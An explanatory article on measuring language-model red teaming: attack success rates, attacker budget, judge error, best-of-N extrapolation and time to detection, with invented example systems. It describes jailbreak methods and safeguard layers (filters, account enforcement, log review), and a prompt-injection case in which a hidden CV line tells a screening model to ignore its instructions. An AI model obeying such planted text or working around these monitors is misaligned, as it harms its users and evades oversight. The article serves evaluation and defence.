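# Measuring LLM red teaming beyond attack success rate: attacker budget, transfer, reproducibility, and time to detection and containment

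## What a red team does and what it can measure

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, usually with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses before hostile attackers do. For large language models, this means trying to get help that the developer forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon, or to turn the model against the person using it. The practice comes from cybersecurity. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) surveyed industry cases and the research literature and found that its meaning for AI is still unsettled. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's tests of more than 100 products, says the company aims to go beyond safety benchmarks for the model alone and imitate real attacks on the whole product.

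A red team searches for new failures and changes its attacks as it learns. Running a test suite, which is a fixed list of attacks, shows only whether a system resists those attacks.

Most published exercises report one main number, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful goals, or of attempts, that count as successful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found ASR in 66 of them. ASR doesn't measure the resources the attacker used, whether the same attacks would work on other systems or when repeated, or whether the defenders noticed them.

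### How developers protect a deployed model

When a company offers a language model to the public, an attacker usually faces a target system made up of the model, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), settings, filters, tools and monitoring. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop that system from giving harmful help. Every safeguard sometimes fails, so developers combine several, an approach the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "defence-in-depth".

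The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. In adversarial training, the training data also includes disguised requests like those attackers send. Developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, so an attacker with a new disguise has a head start.

An input filter checks the user's message to the model, an output filter checks the model's answer, and either can block the exchange. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released that September, describes a two-stage filter. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biological, chemical or cybersecurity risks. A slower reasoning model then compares the answers in those conversations with a list of threats and blocks the high-risk answers. Filters can greatly reduce the success rate of jailbreaks, which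 Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts at 86% for an unguarded model and 4.4% for one behind the company's first generation of classifiers.

Account enforcement acts on the user instead of the message. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it more closely, move it to a stricter configuration, cut off its access to certain capabilities, or suspend or ban it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists warnings and, in severe cases, account termination.

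The outermost layer is the later review of logs. Some misuse, such as an automated influence campaign, looks harmless in each message and becomes visible only across many. Anthropic therefore summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for worrying patterns across an account. It also compares account activity with typical usage and monitors forums where attackers gather.

These layers work at different speeds. A refusal or a filter can act before the user has the answer, while a suspension may come hundreds of messages later. Attacking a bare model doesn't test the slower layers. OpenAI ran one set of jailbreak tests on Astra without its production safeguards, and notes that the results measure only one layer. In separate exercises, its testers attacked the model and its safeguards together. The first kind of test is informative about refusal training, but it can't show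 how quickly the company would have caught the attacker, because nobody was trying to catch attackers during the test.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Known methods include writing the request in a cipher, translating it into a language that is rare in the training data, and splitting a harmful task into questions that each look innocent. Many leading models now resist most of the older methods, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but attackers keep finding new ones. One crowd-sourced project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

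A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, whereas some jailbreaks work on only one request. Studies set different thresholds for the term. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, uses it for attacks that work "across a range of malicious requests" for a given model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had found one in every system it had tested. The difference matters because serious misuse usually takes more than one answer, and a universal jailbreak could be reused to get them. OpenAI worries less about a single response getting past one layer of its biological safeguards because it hypothesizes that someone trying to make a weapon would need repeated, tailored help with many steps.

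Prompt injection has a different victim, the model's user. The attacker plants text in material that the model will read, and the text makes the model act against the user's wishes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate uses a hidden line in a CV to tell the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The candidate does this without access to the recruiter's system.

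Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Current models do not enforce a boundary between the two, as a database can. David C therefore doubts that anyone will fully fix the problem, and advises developers to limit what a model can do when an injection succeeds.

A jailbreak succeeds when the model gives forbidden help, whereas a prompt injection succeeds when the model does something the user never asked for, such as leaking data or making a payment. Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for automated red teaming, tested Astra with 1,810 curated prompt injections. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

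### One exercise, step by step

Suppose a company hires a red team to look for jailbreaks in its general-purpose assistant, Alder. Alder and all figures about it are invented.

The team starts with a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they may do. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) divides a threat model into three parts: the criteria for success, the range of goals, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and information. Alder's threat model describes an outsider with one ordinary account and no inside knowledge of the filters. Real threat models can be much wider. OpenAI's threat model for cyber misuse of Astra also covers harmful work split across several accounts and attackers who have taken over a trusted user's identity.

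Red-team results depend on how much access the testers had. Many of OpenAI's own testers could read Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces before answering) and the internal safeguard policies. Outside testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. This access made the job easier for both groups than it would be for an ordinary user. It is useful for finding weaknesses, but the results give a poor estimate of how much effort an ordinary user would need to exploit them.

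The team then writes 100 harmful goals, which are requests that Alder's usage policy forbids, covering fraud, malicious software and dangerous chemistry. Many researchers instead take their goals from a public list. AdvBench, the list that appeared most often in the review by Wan and colleagues, has 520 goals.

The team then attacks the target system, making up to 10 attempts at each goal. An attempt is one complete try at one goal, and it may take a single query (one message to the system) or a long conversation. The team moves on to the next goal after a success, so its budget for the 100 goals is at most 1,000 attempts.

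A judge, which may be a person, a rule or a model, decides which attempts worked. Among the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used a trained classifier, 35 a language model with written instructions, 14 a simple search for refusal phrases, and 13 human annotators, often in combination. The choice of judge can change the result even in a trivial case. Wan and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for fake news, writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. A search for refusal phrases finds none and records a successful attack, but a human reader may well decide that the headline is harmless. For Alder, a model sorts the responses first, and a human expert then checks every one.

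The attacker reaches 10 of the 100 goals. Because each goal allowed up to 10 attempts, the result is an ASR@10, the share of goals reached at least once within 10 attempts:

ASR@10 = goals reached ÷ goals tried = 10 ÷ 100 = 10%

Success can also be measured per attempt. The red team made 10 attempts at each of the 90 goals it failed to reach, or 900 in total. It reached the other 10 goals on the fifth attempt on average, which adds 50. Ten successes in 950 attempts is a success rate of about 1%, compared with 10% when measured per goal. Both figures are correct, and a reader who doesn't know which one a study reports can be wrong by a factor of ten.

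The team also hands over the 10 exploits, the attacks that succeeded at least once against Alder. For some purposes these matter more than the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof": it finds examples of bad behaviour that nobody had thought to look for, but does not estimate how common they are. One confirmed exploit shows that a vulnerability exists, whereas a rate of zero would have shown only that this attacker, with this budget, failed on these 100 goals.

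### The same rate on a different system

The red team runs the same exercise on a second invented system, Birch, and again reaches 10 goals in 950 attempts. In both exercises, the defenders have agreed to leave the attacker's account open after their monitoring flags it, so the test can finish.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Goals reached, out of 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Attempts made | 950 | 950 |
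| Queries per attempt | 1 | 20 |
| Queries spent per goal reached | 95 | 1,900 |
| Exploits that still work after rewording | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Attempt at which monitoring flags the account | 700th | 40th |
| Goals reached by then | 7 | 0 |

The attacker can break Alder with a single message but succeeds against Birch only in long conversations, so each success on Birch takes twenty times as many queries, counting those in failed attempts. Nearly all the exploits that work on Alder still work when the attacker rephrases them, so blocking their exact wording would achieve little. Most of the exploits that work on Birch fail when rephrased.

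The difference in detection may matter most. If Birch's owner closed accounts as soon as monitoring flagged them, this attacker would have achieved none of the goals, and the 10% would count successes that were possible only because the test let the attacker continue after being flagged. If Alder's owner acted just as quickly, the attacker would already have achieved seven goals. An attacker with a supply of fresh accounts belongs in a separate threat model.

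Birch does better on every measure here, but a real system might do better on some and worse on others. Attacker effort and detection can also be linked. David C observes that attackers will probably have to refine a prompt injection before it works, and that their failed tool calls can reveal them early. Defenders get no such warning from an exploit that works the first time.

The effort needed to jailbreak a system can vary widely. The AI Security Institute tested the biological-misuse safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart and found a universal jailbreak in each. The finished attacks performed similarly, but the first took an expert 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new technique.

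Five measurements capture what the shared 10% conceals, and each answers its own question:

- Attacker budget: what does a success cost in attempts, queries, tokens (the fragments of text that models process), computation, money or expert hours?
- Transfer: of the exploits that work in one setting, what share also work after rewording or translation, or on another model or a new version?
- Reproducibility: when someone runs the same exploit again in the same setting, how often does it succeed?
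- Detection: how much time passes, or how many attempts does the attacker make, before the defender identifies the attack?
- Containment: once the defender has identified it, how long does the exploit go on working for the attacker?

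## What an attack success rate can and cannot compare

The comparison of Alder and Birch was fair in one respect, since the same team attacked both systems with the same goals, limit on attempts and kind of judge. Published attack success rates (ASRs) seldom come from such closely matched tests. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that differences in ASR are often not a sound basis for calling one system safer or one attack stronger than another.

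They compare an ASR to the survival rate in a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients survive three years on a new drug, against 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors care about these percentages because they estimate how other patients would fare. An ASR likewise estimates the probability that an attack on a given system reaches a goal drawn from the relevant range. The three parts of the threat model determine that probability: the success criterion, the distribution of goals, and the conditions of the attack. If a tester changes any of them, the probability can change while the system stays the same.

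Two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared only if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A comparison of three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another fails this condition, however many patients take part. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate estimates its own probability without systematic error. Confidence intervals can't correct a failure of either condition, because they cover only the chance variation in a sample.

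### One response against the best of 392

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak that varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, they reported an ASR of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, an attack that adds a computed string of characters to the request.

Chouldechova and colleagues traced how each figure was produced. GCG refined its string over 500 steps for each request, and the model then responded once to the final version. Generation Exploitation collected 8 responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model selected the most promising response, and the judge evaluated only that one. The 0.31 is therefore a one-shot rate, or ASR@1, while the 0.89 is a best-of-K rate, close to an ASR@392.

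The difference can be enormous. If each response succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K responses is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, the chance of at least one success is 0.98. A request that succeeds once in a hundred tries will therefore nearly always count as a success for Generation Exploitation and nearly always as a failure for GCG. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but we can't tell from these two success rates. A closer match would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 of its 500 intermediate strings worked.

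The Microsoft team also reran the experiment, drawing 49 responses to each request under every setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is), while the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with randomness. More randomness made success less likely on many requests, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancel in the one-shot average, but a small chance per response becomes a larger chance of at least one success in 49 responses.

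Best-of-K is a legitimate measure because a real attacker can try again. *The Great Pretender* (2026) adapts a statistical method from Feng and colleagues, who hold that ASR@N reflects operational risk more faithfully than ASR@1. Problems arise when a study compares one kind of rate with the other or doesn't make clear which it used. Chouldechova and colleagues often found that papers defined the rate ambiguously and that the published code omitted the calculation.

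Even with a label such as "Top-1", an attack success rate can be ambiguous. In an invented test with 10 goals and three jailbreak templates, template A reaches goals 1 to 4, template B reaches goals 4 to 6, and template C reaches goals 7 to 9.

| What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts, out of all 30 | 33% |
| Goals reached by the best single template | 40% |
| Goals reached by at least one template | 90% |

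Some jailbreak papers use "Top-1" for the 40% and others use it for the 90%. Tests of several models working together use still other units. *SoK* (2026), a review of 44 works on the security of such systems, found 13 that compute an ASR, with different units and success conditions. It recommends putting the unit in the name, as in "per-message ASR" or "per-run ASR".

### Asking again without a jailbreak

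If repetition alone raises a rate, a study that scores a jailbreak on its best of K tries should compare it with the best of K plain repetitions of the request. Many studies use a much weaker baseline. Chu and colleagues, for example, tested 17 jailbreak methods and counted a goal as reached if any of about 50 tries worked, but their baseline was a single response to the unmodified request.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated that baseline on Llama 2 7B Chat with 50 responses per request instead of one. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best jailbreak scored 0.88 on this model, and most of the others scored below 0.6.

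The Microsoft team used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, so 0.83 and 0.88 aren't strictly comparable. The team also set the temperature to 2.0, twice the highest value in the Generation Exploitation experiments, and many of the requests weren't clearly harmful. Llama 2 dates from 2023. The experiment illustrates how repeated sampling affects attack success rates, but it doesn't show how robust today's models are.

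A baseline can avoid the unusual temperature. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeatedly sampled 50 unmodified AdvBench requests at temperature 0.8, the documented default of Ollama, a program for running models locally. The study also shows why matching budgets is difficult. It limited a rewriting attack to five responses per goal by replacing five separate searches with one. This changed how the attack searches as well as how many responses it gets, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the limit.

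### "Harmful" requests that are not harmful

Chu and colleagues' 160 requests succeeded surprisingly often without any jailbreak, at rates from 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat to 0.52 on Vicuna 7B, another open model. In some categories the rate was at least 0.8. Either the models were very unsafe or the requests were poor tests of safety.

Chouldechova and colleagues found many requests that a model could answer without violating the providers' policies under any reasonable reading. One asks how adult content creators manage their online presence. They also checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many of them asked whether the model could do something forbidden, and a model that answers "yes, what do you need?" hasn't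 yet done it. Chu and colleagues had reported ASRs above 0.80 for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban, but the requests are too weak to show that the models violated the ban that often.

Attack success rates are also hard to compare between categories, because nobody calibrates the difficulty of the requests. A higher rate for adult content than for crime may mean only that the adult content requests were easier.

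Prompt sets can also understate a model's vulnerability. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, another widely used list, and found them full of blatant phrases such as "commit identity theft", which even minimally skilled criminals rarely use. A model that refuses because of such phrases will have a low ASR, which may overstate its resistance to someone who words the request carefully.

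### What judge error does to a rate

Even with well-chosen requests, a rate depends on who or what decides that an attack worked. For one response per request, Chouldechova and colleagues write the effect of judge error as

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Here, a is the true probability that an attack succeeds. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes. A perfect judge has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so the expected ASR equals a.

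Their example has two equally vulnerable systems and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability (a) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

For system A, the sum is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. System B looks considerably less safe, but only because the judge errs differently on its responses. More data wouldn't help, since both rates would converge to the wrong values. Using the same judge for both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, even if the judge is equally accurate on both.

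False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as they should be on a well-defended system. Suppose the true probability of success is 1% and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. The expected ASR is then 5.9%, and about 85% of the recorded successes are false positives.

Best-of-K counting makes this worse because every extra response gives the judge another chance to err. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, with independent errors, will find at least one "success" in 50 harmless responses about 39% of the time. Such errors may account for some of the 0.83 from plain resampling.

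The choice of judge can reverse which of two models has the higher ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test by Andriushchenko and colleagues on two of Anthropic's Claude models. A rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

### How reliable model judges are

Recent evidence is mixed, partly because researchers disagree about what the judge should look for. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. A judge may check whether the model complied with the request or whether the response could plausibly cause harm. These two checks can give different results, as they did with the joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla.

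To isolate the effect of the evaluator, Wan and colleagues applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under GCG attacks. A human annotator found success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, no real difference. The HarmBench classifier, a model trained to label such responses, gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation tool reversed the order, with 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier had missed many answers to misinformation requests, while the moderation tool had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The human labels are only a reference point, because they come from a single annotator and may also contain errors.

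The ASR also depends on the score at which an attack counts as successful. When one judge scored responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

Large differences depended less on the choice of evaluator. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that edits the model's internals to remove its tendency to refuse, and all eight evaluators scored it at least 58 percentage points above GCG. Even a poor judge can get the order right when the gap is that large, but it may not when two models differ by three points.

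A judge can have high overall accuracy and still fail to identify successful attacks. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing evaluation methods on 330 human-labelled responses, excluding obvious refusals. Two of the methods missed every successful attack, yet one of them was still 78% accurate because most of the attacks had failed. The method from Chu and colleagues' benchmark caught 99% of the successes but also labelled about nine in ten failures as successes. JailMeter's own method reached 97% accuracy, but on a dataset its developers had built and labelled by their own criterion.

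In the most negative result, from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels and found that automated judges did only slightly better than chance on average. On some requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and wrong. Schwinn and colleagues then corrected each attack's ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that humans also considered harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved the Best-of-N attack, which makes small random changes to a request and resamples many times, from the highest ASR to the lowest. However, the sample makes judges look worse than they would in ordinary use, because humans labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. This leaves out the plain refusals that are easy to classify.

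Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, kept the judging instructions fixed and changed only the judge model. The reported ASR of I-GCG, a refinement of GCG, ranged from 6% to 88%. All three judges were small models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Each judge also guided the attack it scored, so the range reflects differences in both the judging and the attacks.

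When a judge guides an attack, the attack can become tuned to that judge's scoring. *AMT-X* (2026) scored its attacks with the same jury of models that had guided them, and it describes its ASR as an upper bound for an attacker who sees only the target's replies.

Some judges agree closely with human annotators. *RedDarwin* (2026) compared its judge with two annotators on 100 responses and found agreement of 95% and 96%. The paper counted only the top score on a five-point scale as a success. The judge's ASR on this sample was 47%, against 42% and 45% for the humans.

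*ATTCK-R* (2026) tested three models as judges on conversations that two cybersecurity doctoral students had labelled. Their F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of real violations caught, were 86%, 66% and 62%. The best judge's estimated error rates were an FPR of about 0.12 and a false negative rate of about 0.15, which means a TPR of about 0.85. The paper estimates that the resulting error in its ASR is roughly 2.5 percentage points. By the formula above, the error is that small only if the true rate is between about 35% and 54%. With this judge, a system that never gave harmful help would have a measured ASR of about 12%.

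A researcher who knows the error rates can turn the formula around to estimate the true probability:

a = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Correcting for the error rates of the *ATTCK-R* judge lowers a reported attack success rate of 20% to about 11%. The correction works only if those error rates hold for the system and attack being tested, and the studies by Wan and by Schwinn show how much they can vary. A good validation result from another paper is therefore weak evidence that a judge is accurate in a new study. Checking a sample of the new study's own responses by hand is much better.

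### What a report must state

Chouldechova and colleagues direct these criticisms at comparisons of attack success rates. They exempt red teaming that only tries to show that a successful attack exists, since such work need not produce a measurement.

An attack success rate can provide information that a single failure can't, but a test of ordinary size can give real evidence only about common failures and very little about rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if 520 independent requests produce no harmful response, the odds that the system's harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of almost 14. The same result barely changes the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05%.

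The recommendations of Chouldechova and colleagues and of Wan and colleagues, together with the problems described above, suggest what a report should state if readers are to use its rate:

- the success criterion, including whether compliance is enough or the response must be capable of causing harm
- where the goals came from, and whether complying with each would really break the stated policy
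- the target system's version and settings, including temperature and any filters
- the number of attempts and responses allowed per goal, and whether the rate counts goals or attempts
- the result of sending the unmodified requests the same number of times
- the judge's model version, instructions and cutoff, and whether it also guided the attack
- the judge's true and false positive rates against human labels, separately for each target system and attack
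- the outcome of every attempt, so that others can recalculate the rate on a different basis

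## How many attempts a first success takes

An attack success rate holds only for the number of attempts the tester allowed. A real attacker may make more, and a system that resists ten attempts at a goal may fail on the hundredth. A tester can measure this directly by making a thousand attempts at every goal, but it takes less work to make a few and calculate the success rate for larger numbers of attempts. This calculation is easy if every goal is equally hard, but very inaccurate if some goals are harder than others.

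### From one attempt to many

The formula for at least one success in K responses applies equally to N attempts at a goal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one success is the remainder:

P(success within N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

To find how many attempts give a chosen probability of success q, set the formula equal to q and solve for N:

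N = ln(1 − q) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up

| p per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The average number of attempts to a first success is 1/p, which is 100 when p is 0.01. The median is 69, because a few very long runs pull the average up. An attacker limited to 100 attempts fails 37% of the time.

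By the same formula, if p were 3%, 100 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. A hundred failures in a row are therefore fair evidence that p is below 3%, but not enough to tell whether it is 1% or zero.

For a list of goals, ASR@N is the average of these probabilities over the list. Some papers use the same notation for something else. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) uses "ASR@4" for the share of goals for which the judge scored a response at least 4 on a harm scale from 0 to 5, so the 4 is a harm score rather than a number of attempts.

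### Why an average probability misleads

Two hypothetical systems have nearly the same ASR@1. On the even system, each attempt at any goal succeeds with probability p = 0.1. On the uneven system, every attempt succeeds for a tenth of the goals (p = 1), and the rest have p = 0.001.

| | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| ASR@1 | 10% | 10.1% |
| ASR@44 | 99% | 14% |
| Attempts per goal for an ASR of 99% | 44 | 4,498 |

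On the uneven system, the first attempt reaches all the easy goals. The next 43 attempts add only about four percentage points, since each hard goal has just a 4.3% chance of falling within 44 attempts:

ASR@44 = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.999^44) ≈ 0.14

A tester who measured only ASR@1 and put 0.1 into the formula would predict 99% for both systems. With independent attempts, the formula overestimates ASR@N whenever some goals are harder than others, because ASR@N for a given average p is highest when all goals are equally hard. The average therefore gives an upper limit on ASR@N but not a good estimate.

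The spread also affects which attack looks stronger. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, had a higher success rate at one attempt (ASR@1) than an attack that makes random changes to the text. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead. At 1,000 attempts they had reached 93% of the goals, against 75% for ADV-LLM, so anyone worried about persistent attackers would have picked the wrong attack by comparing ASR@1 alone.

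### Extrapolating from a small test

The random-changes attack comes from John Hughes and colleagues, who introduced Best-of-N jailbreaking in 2024. They noticed that success rates rise with N in a regular way, approximately

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

This relationship is a straight line on suitable logarithmic scales, so a tester can fit the line at small N and extend it to larger N. But the slope b differed greatly between combinations of attack, target and judge, and the observation alone didn't explain why.

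Feng and colleagues explain the slope by the spread in difficulty. Their method, SABER, assumes that the success probabilities of the goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average probability is α ÷ (α + β). A small α means that many goals have probabilities close to zero. Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives the share of goals still unreached after N attempts:

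1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N)] ÷ [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N, the expression simplifies to

ASR@N ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)

When ASR@N is close to 1, this is nearly the same as the formula from Hughes and colleagues, with α as the slope. Making ten times as many attempts divides the share of goals not yet reached by 10^α. That factor is 3.2 if α is 0.5. If α is 0.15, it is only 1.4, because most of the remaining goals are nearly impossible to reach.

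To use the method, a tester makes n attempts at each goal, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The version that usually worked best then starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only α to extend it:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n ÷ N)^α

Suppose a test of 100 attempts per goal gives an ASR@100 of 80% and an α of 0.5. The prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.2 × 0.316, or about 94%.

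The same relationship can run in reverse. Budget@τ is the predicted number of attempts per goal at which the attacker will have reached a share τ of the goals:

Budget@τ ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n) ÷ (1 − τ)]^(1/α)

In the example, Budget@95% is 100 × (0.20 ÷ 0.05)², or 1,600 attempts. With the same ASR@100 and an α of 0.25, it would be 25,600, because risk grows more slowly when α is smaller. (One sentence in the paper mistakenly associates a small α with rapid growth in risk.) Budget@τ is easier to interpret than a bare rate because it is in units of attacker effort, but it is very sensitive to α.

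### How well the predictions did

Feng and colleagues tested SABER by comparing its predictions of ASR@1000 with measured values. They took 159 requests from HarmBench and ran three attacks on two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with two automated judges, for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. For each combination they made 10,000 attempts at every request, which gave them a reliable ASR@1000. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request at random and used SABER to predict ASR@1000 from them.

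SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^N, was off by 12.04 points. The simpler method fails on hard requests because it sets p to zero if none of 100 attempts succeeds, and so predicts that the attacker will never succeed, however many more attempts they make. SABER treats 100 failures as a sign that p is probably small.

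Quadrupling the attempts per request, from 50 to 200, reduced the average error only from 2.3 points to 1.3. Using 40 of the requests instead of all 159 raised it to 2.9. With about 800 attempts in total, ten attempts at each of 80 requests gave a smaller error than 20 at each of 40 or five at each of 159. In simulations with larger pools of requests, about ten attempts per request also worked best, so a tester who can make only a limited number of attempts will often do better to add requests than to repeat the same ones.

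Feng and colleagues give three examples of the reverse calculation, each starting from 200 attempts per request:

| Attack and target | Attempts needed for 95% | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random text changes, Llama 3.1 8B | 484 | 466 |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama 3.1 8B | 320 | 382 |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | 223 | 197 |

Jailbreak-R1 is a reasoning model trained to rewrite requests. The predictions are close, but none extrapolates far beyond the sample. The attacker needed at most two and a half times as many attempts as the tester had already made, and in the last row the predicted number of attempts was lower than the number already sampled.

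### Where the extrapolation breaks down

The assumed Beta distribution didn't always fit. It passed statistical checks for nine of the 12 combinations, failed for two and was marginal for one, which also had the largest prediction error, at 6 points. Feng and colleagues attribute the poor fits to borderline test results or to too many requests that almost always or almost never succeed, like those on the uneven system above.

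Some goals may be impossible for a given attack, for example because a filter blocks every version of the request. A Beta distribution gives p = 0 no probability, so the basic formula predicts that the attack eventually succeeds on every goal. Feng and colleagues extend the formula so that a share π of the goals has p = 0 and the success rate levels off at 1 − π. A small test can't estimate π well, because 100 attempts will almost certainly all fail whether a goal has p = 0.0001 or p = 0.

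The power law also breaks down on any finite list of goals. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) made 10,000 random variations of each prompt and calculated that the share of unbroken prompts follows a power law in the attacker's budget up to a point, then falls exponentially. Beyond that point, the hardest prompt on the list dominates the average, and its chance of surviving N independent attempts falls exponentially as (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The break comes later on longer lists. Extrapolating the power law far beyond the tested budget therefore describes the wider population of goals from which the list came, and can be wrong about the list itself.

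False positives from the judge also accumulate over repeated attempts, as they do in any best-of-K count. SABER can't remove these errors because its ground truth came from the same automated judges as its samples. In some cases, the choice of judge mattered more than the prediction error. For random text changes on Llama 3.1 8B, ASR@1000 was 98% with one judge and 88% with the other.

The experiments used one list of requests, no system prompt and two models that were well behind the frontier by 2026. The fitted α and β apply only to a particular attack, target, judge and set of goals, so a tester who changes any of these has to fit them again. Within those limits, there is good evidence that the method can predict results for ten times as many attempts as the tester made. Feng and colleagues found that when the predictions were wrong, they were more often too low than too high, so a cautious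 developer would treat them as slightly optimistic about safety.

### First success as a survival problem

In the Alder exercise, the attacker made an average of 95 attempts per goal reached. The attacker reached 10 of 100 goals, on the fifth attempt on average, and gave up on the other 90 after ten attempts each. The average of five understates how many attempts a success takes because it leaves out the 900 attempts on goals the attacker never reached.

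The average number of attempts among successes can be almost useless as a measure of difficulty, because when the chance of success per attempt (p) is small, the average mostly reflects where the tester stopped. With a limit of ten attempts, a success is about equally likely to come on any of the ten, so the average is close to 5.5 whether p is 0.01 or 0.001. If the tester raised the limit to 100, the average for p = 0.001 would rise to about 50, although the system hadn't changed.

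If a red-teaming run stops after ten failed attempts, the first success would have taken at least 11 attempts, but the exact number is unknown. Statisticians call such a result censored. Similarly, when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive, statisticians know that those patients survived at least until the end of the trial, but not how much longer they will live.

A survival curve plots the share of goals that the attacker hasn't yet reached after each number of attempts, which equals 1 − ASR@N. The median is the number of attempts at which the curve falls to 50%. On Alder, the curve is still at 90% after the tenth attempt, so the median can only be reported as "more than 10 attempts".

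If every unsuccessful run stops at the same limit, drawing the curve only takes counting. It becomes harder when runs stop at different points. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of illicit assistance by AI agents, uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool from medicine. At each step k, n_k is the number of runs still going and d_k is the number that succeed at that step. The estimate multiplies together the shares that survive each step:

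S(N) = (1 − d_1/n_1) × (1 − d_2/n_2) × … × (1 − d_N/n_N)

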